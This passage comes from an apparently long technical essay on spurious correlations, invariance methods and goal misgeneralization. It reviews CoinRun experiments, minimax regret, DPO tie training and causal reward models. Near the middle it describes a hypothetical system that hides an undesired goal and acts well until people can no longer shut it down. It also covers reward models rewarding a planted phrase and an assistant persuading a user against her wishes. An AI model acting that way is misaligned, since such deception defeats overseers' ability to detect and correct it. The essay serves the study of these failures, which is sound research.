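IRM would not help in this example if the two sites are its environments. Notes with the clue mention drug abuse 92% of the time at A but 43% at B, so the clue alone violates IRM's constraint. A representation that includes the site satisfies the constraint, because none of its values occur at both sites and there is nothing to compare. IRM therefore returns the same predictor as ERM. Tan and colleagues derive a different condition, which requires that predictions not depend on the site among notes with the same label. The clue meets this condition but the site does not. Group DRO would also choose the clue if its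 groups are the four combinations of site and label.

### Whether the methods would win on better benchmarks

There is fairly good evidence that many benchmarks fail to test for spurious features, but this doesn't imply that the specialized methods would beat ERM on benchmarks that did.

The best recent evidence for these methods comes from text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* created shortcuts in three datasets by three mechanisms and inverted them at test time. IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. If a method loses $L$ points on familiar data and gains $G$ on inverted data, it does better overall than ordinary training once the inverted share exceeds $L/(L+G)$. These ranges put the threshold between 4% and 63%, depending on the task. IRM therefore has an advantage when inversions are expected, but inversion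 is also the kind of shift that favours it most.

Other results are less clear. On a version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training examples. With 2,000, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The paper also suggests that the shifts in DomainBed are too subtle and involve too many features for methods like IRM to pick up. If so, changing the shifts so that they hurt ERM would not necessarily help these methods.

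*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that also receive a little unlabelled data from the test environment. On three benchmarks with strong spurious correlations, most existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but only 6.6 on Colored MNIST. A well-specified benchmark can therefore show large gains over ERM, though not for every robustness method.

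Which method wins also depends on the kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new data contain features absent from training, such as a new drawing style, from correlation shift, where the link between familiar features and the label changes. Algorithms that beat ERM on one kind of shift usually had limitations on the other. IRM would probably rank higher on benchmarks with more reversed correlations, but a user would still need to know which kind of shift to expect.

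## What the results imply for training an AI system towards an intended goal

Choosing a goal for an AI system raises the same problem as choosing features for a classifier. Developers reward the system for behaviour that serves the goal they intend, but throughout training that behaviour may also serve a different goal. If the two goals later require different behaviour, the system may competently pursue the wrong one, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

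### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

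Reaching the coin is like an invariant feature, because it earns the reward in every level. Reaching the end is like a spurious feature. The CoinRun training levels contain no information about which one to trust, whereas Colored MNIST contains some, because colour and shape disagree on many of its training images.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for learning invariant predictors might help. But IRM needs environments in which the proxy's link to the reward varies. If each training level counts as an environment, the coin is at the end in all of them, so both goals satisfy the constraint. (Even when the links do vary, the linear guarantee needs more environments than spurious features.)

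The parallel is also loose because people can measure and balance an input feature, but they have to infer a goal from behaviour. Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have learned to move right or to seek the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had apparently learned different proxies, so there may be no single "learned goal" to correct.

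Environment labels are rare too. Benchmarks record which hospital or camera each example came from, but a large collection of web text doesn't come sorted into environments that differ in the relevant way.

Finally, an agent's actions change its own data, so it can cause its own distribution shift, unlike a classifier of animal photographs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent that earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward, so the data did not distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cleared the forest, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

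### Goals that agree on all the training data

Shah et al. and Langosco et al. emphasize that training data can be consistent with more than one goal. If two policies choose the same actions in every training situation, ERM, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO give them the same score, because all four methods score a policy by its outputs on the training data. The policy that results from training then depends on inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution that the network and the algorithm tend to find.

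Sometimes only the designer's intention determines which goal is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour.

A guarantee therefore needs situations in which the goals differ, or another source of information, such as a way to inspect the network's internal reasoning. Anticipating every condition that stayed fixed during training is much harder than moving a coin in a video game. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when the user would now prefer video calls.

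Some situations may also be too dangerous to create. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that people will shut it down if it behaves badly. It would act exactly like a well-intentioned system until people could no longer shut it down. To tell the two apart by their behaviour, developers would have to give the system a real chance to escape their control, or a simulated chance that it can't recognize as a test.

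The logic seems right, but it shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

### Varied data and minimax regret

A more optimistic conclusion is that the impossibility results concern general guarantees, and that developers can still remove the proxies they know about. Langosco and colleagues' own results support this, since placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training data prevented it in CoinRun.

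The share of varied data needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the proxy was the top-left corner, ordinary training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When the proxy was a dish that usually sat with the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough.

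Rare exceptions may not be enough to train an agent towards the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average return of 0.99, compared with 1 for an agent that always finds the cheese, so training that ends within 0.01 of the optimum could produce either agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy fails in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training situations, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return pursues the proxy everywhere.

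They propose to minimize the worst-case regret instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$. The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in most mazes but 1 in the exceptions, so an adversary that picks mazes with high regret will pick the exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mixture of these mazes.

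This is close to Group DRO but doesn't require group labels. Using regret instead of return also handles impossible cases. If the cheese is out of reach in one maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so worst-case return can't rank them. Every policy has zero regret in that maze, so the adversary doesn't select it.

In the experiments, the best version prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one in 100,000. But it computed the regret exactly by solving each maze, which isn't possible in most real tasks. When regret was estimated from the agent's own past scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests. If the training data contained no exceptions, the method worked only when the adversary could create some by editing mazes.

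The ordinary agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and in one game, training them for much longer helped only slightly. Undertraining therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, though other settings might matter. The more important limitation is that the guarantee assumes developers can train the agent in situations where the goals differ, and can reward it correctly there. The method finds such situations when they are rare and amplifies them, but it doesn't solve the problem when nobody can safely create them.

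### Tie training

Language models often learn from human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without first training a separate model of the annotators. The preferred answers may tend to be longer or more flattering, so length and flattery can become proxies for quality.

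Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO for a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. If the weights stay small, they satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\theta$ contains the changes that training makes to the weights, $\mu$ contains the average difference in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer, $\Sigma$ contains the average products of these differences, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

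For example, suppose that the preferred answer is better by 0.6 on average and longer by 0.5, that both differences have an average square of 1, and that their average product is 0.5. Quality then gets a weight of 0.47 and length gets 0.27, in units of $2/\beta$. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change these weights. If longer answers later tend to be worse, the weight on length does harm.

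Moya, Semendinger and colleagues state that correlated spurious features "generically" get some weight, but there are exceptions. In the example, length gets no weight if the average difference in length is exactly 0.3, the value predicted from its link with quality. This happens, for instance, if annotators judge only by quality and their choices follow the logistic model that DPO assumes. So length is a problem when it helps predict the annotators' choices beyond what quality predicts, or when the model fits those choices badly, and not merely because it correlates with quality.

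Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and picks the "preferred" one at random. If the model scores one answer higher by a margin $m$, its average loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is lowest at $m = 0$, so training pushes the model towards indifference. If half of the pairs in the example are ties whose lengths differ as much as those of the other pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.11, while the weight on quality rises to 0.54. The weight on length shrinks but doesn't disappear, because, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out, random labels leave the bias in the original pairs as it was.

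The main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees were also correlated with the better hotel. The table gives the model's accuracy when Moya, Semendinger and colleagues kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

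| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Tie training did not reduce performance on familiar data here, whereas IRM usually does when it helps. But the experiment favoured tie training, because the hotels were artificial and the researchers chose ties with large differences in details they knew to be irrelevant. With ties that differed little in those details, accuracy under reversal was 77%, so the choice of ties matters a lot. The main comparison is also with ordinary DPO rather than DPO on rebalanced data, and rebalancing was a strong baseline in the image experiments.

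In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the ties. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, so they selected the ties where its preference was strongest. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way raised accuracy under reversal to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for random ties. On a second task, the preferred answer was always the safer one, and in training it usually contained more emojis. Selected ties reached 68.4% and random ties 59.3%. So 500 well-chosen ties only partly solved the problem, even when the researchers knew exactly what the spurious feature was and could delete it from the text.

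More varied data may help even without ties. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that DPO is more likely to pick up spurious features when the answers come from a few pairs of models than when they come from a larger and more diverse pool. Using a diverse pool is a useful precaution against quirks of particular models, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards length that all the annotators share.

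### Causal reward models

Many developers first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, the language model learns to produce that feature.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to prevent this. It splits the network's representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and predicts the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent it from succeeding. An information bottleneck also limits how much the causal part can contain. The table shows how often the reward models picked the answer people preferred.

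| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar data | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar data | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue, familiar data, with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |

In the first four rows, CausalRM gains about as much on familiar data as on new datasets, so it seems to be a slightly better reward model overall. All the methods started from the same base network, but these gains are small enough that tuning could matter, as it did for ERM on Waterbirds.

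The result in the last row is more impressive. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then added it to preferred and rejected answers equally often at test time. The standard model lost 11.4 points, while CausalRM lost only 1.7.

It isn't clear why this works. When only one of the two training answers has the phrase, that answer is preferred 94% of the time. The phrase therefore predicts the preference well, and the training objective pushes good predictors out of the non-causal part. Nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as spurious, as we would expect from the identifiability results, since there are no environments or interventions. The bottleneck may account for most of the robustness, because an earlier method that uses a bottleneck without the split lost only 4.0 points. However,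 when Yang and colleagues used that earlier method to train a language model on mathematics, the model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, so robustness to one planted phrase doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize.

Other methods apply invariance more directly. For example, the reward should stay the same if only the length of an answer changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is very hard to halve the length of an answer without changing anything else, so it requires only that the predicted reward be statistically independent of length, which is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality, and adds pairs that should count as ties. One way to make a tie is to pair two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither is useful.

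Researchers have also developed robust versions of preference optimization, some of them based on DRO. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues say this work addresses random or adversarial errors rather than systematic spurious features. A preference for long answers that every annotator shares doesn't look like noise, so a method that protects against a small share of wrong labels could still learn it.

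### Learning several goals and asking which is right

If the data fit several goals, a system could learn more than one and then find out which is right. DivDis does this for classifiers. According to *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), it trains one network with several outputs and penalizes the outputs for sharing information on a second, unlabelled dataset. For example, if all the labelled cows stand on grass but the unlabelled photographs include cows on sand, one output could learn to use the animal's shape and another the background, and somebody would then have to choose between them.

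Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea, which they call concept extrapolation, to CoinRun:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and save the images.
3. Find two reward functions that both fit the original rewards but differ on the new images.
4. Show a person a typical high-reward image for each function and ask which is right.
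5. Train the agent on the new kind of level with the chosen reward function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.5% |
| Standard | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beats one that always goes right. The agent with the human's answer does much better, and in one level it turns back for a coin it had jumped over. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the agent with the human's answer had practice on the new levels. But this practice lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million steps of original training, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. A more useful baseline would be an ordinary agent trained with a few randomly placed coins, since that change had worked well for Langosco and colleagues. The algorithm is also proprietary,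 which makes the result harder to check.

The experiment qualifies the claim that a guarantee needs training situations in which the goals differ. The agent still needed to see such situations, but a single answer from a person was enough to replace the rewards there. This could save a lot of labelling. It works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and the person can recognize it, which is easy with two goals and a picture of a coin.

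A more cautious system could keep every goal that fits the data and ask a person whenever those goals conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be too conservative. If each of 20 rival goals independently conflicted with the intended one in 5% of situations, the system would have to ask in 64% of situations. Weighting the goals by plausibility would reduce the number of questions but make the system's behaviour depend heavily on the weights.

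### Whether larger models change the picture

Some alignment researchers argue that scaling up ordinary training on fixed datasets may not be enough. The argument builds on a remark by Krueger and colleagues about unobserved causes. Suppose half the days in the training data are rainy. On rainy days, 80% of people carry umbrellas and 60% take taxis, whether or not they have an umbrella. On dry days, both figures are 10%. If the weather isn't recorded, the best prediction is that 54% of people with umbrellas take taxis. In a city where it rains on 10% of days, the right figure is 34%. More data from the same mixture of places won't correct this, and adding some data from the dry city only moves the prediction part of the way towards 34%.

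The problem gets worse when a system uses its predictions to act. A system trying to sell taxi rides might hand out umbrellas, which would not sell any more rides. Its actions would also create situations unlike those in its training data. Researchers who make this argument doubt that invariance methods will solve the problem, because those methods need environment labels and have performed poorly in practice. For these researchers, the main uncertainty is whether fine-tuning can correct spurious relationships that a model learned earlier.

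Other researchers think results on small image and tabular models are weak evidence about large language models. Text often includes the missing variable, such as the name of the city or a mention of rain. The training data for language models also includes a great deal of text about causes and effects, and about what people want. When an instruction is ambiguous, these models can detect the ambiguity and respond with a clarifying question.

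A model that already represents the intended concept needs less data to learn to use it, as last-layer retraining showed for images. The hotel experiment suggests that fine-tuning can also shift a language model's reliance from one feature to another. But these results also show that a model can represent the right concept and still rely on the wrong one. Yang and colleagues built their dialogue reward models on a seven-billion-parameter language model, which surely represents the difference between a helpful answer and a stock phrase, but the standard reward model still learned to reward the phrase.

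Asking questions can itself be a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher is an old model, so this is weak evidence about how often current models make such mistakes, but it does show that a model can learn to ask questions without learning to recognize when one is needed.

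Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent has learned a causal model of its environment, but an agent could use an accurate causal model to pursue almost any goal. In Shah and colleagues' scheduling example, the assistant may know that the user prefers a video call and still try to persuade her to meet at a restaurant. It would have no reason to ask which she prefers, because her answer would not change its goal.
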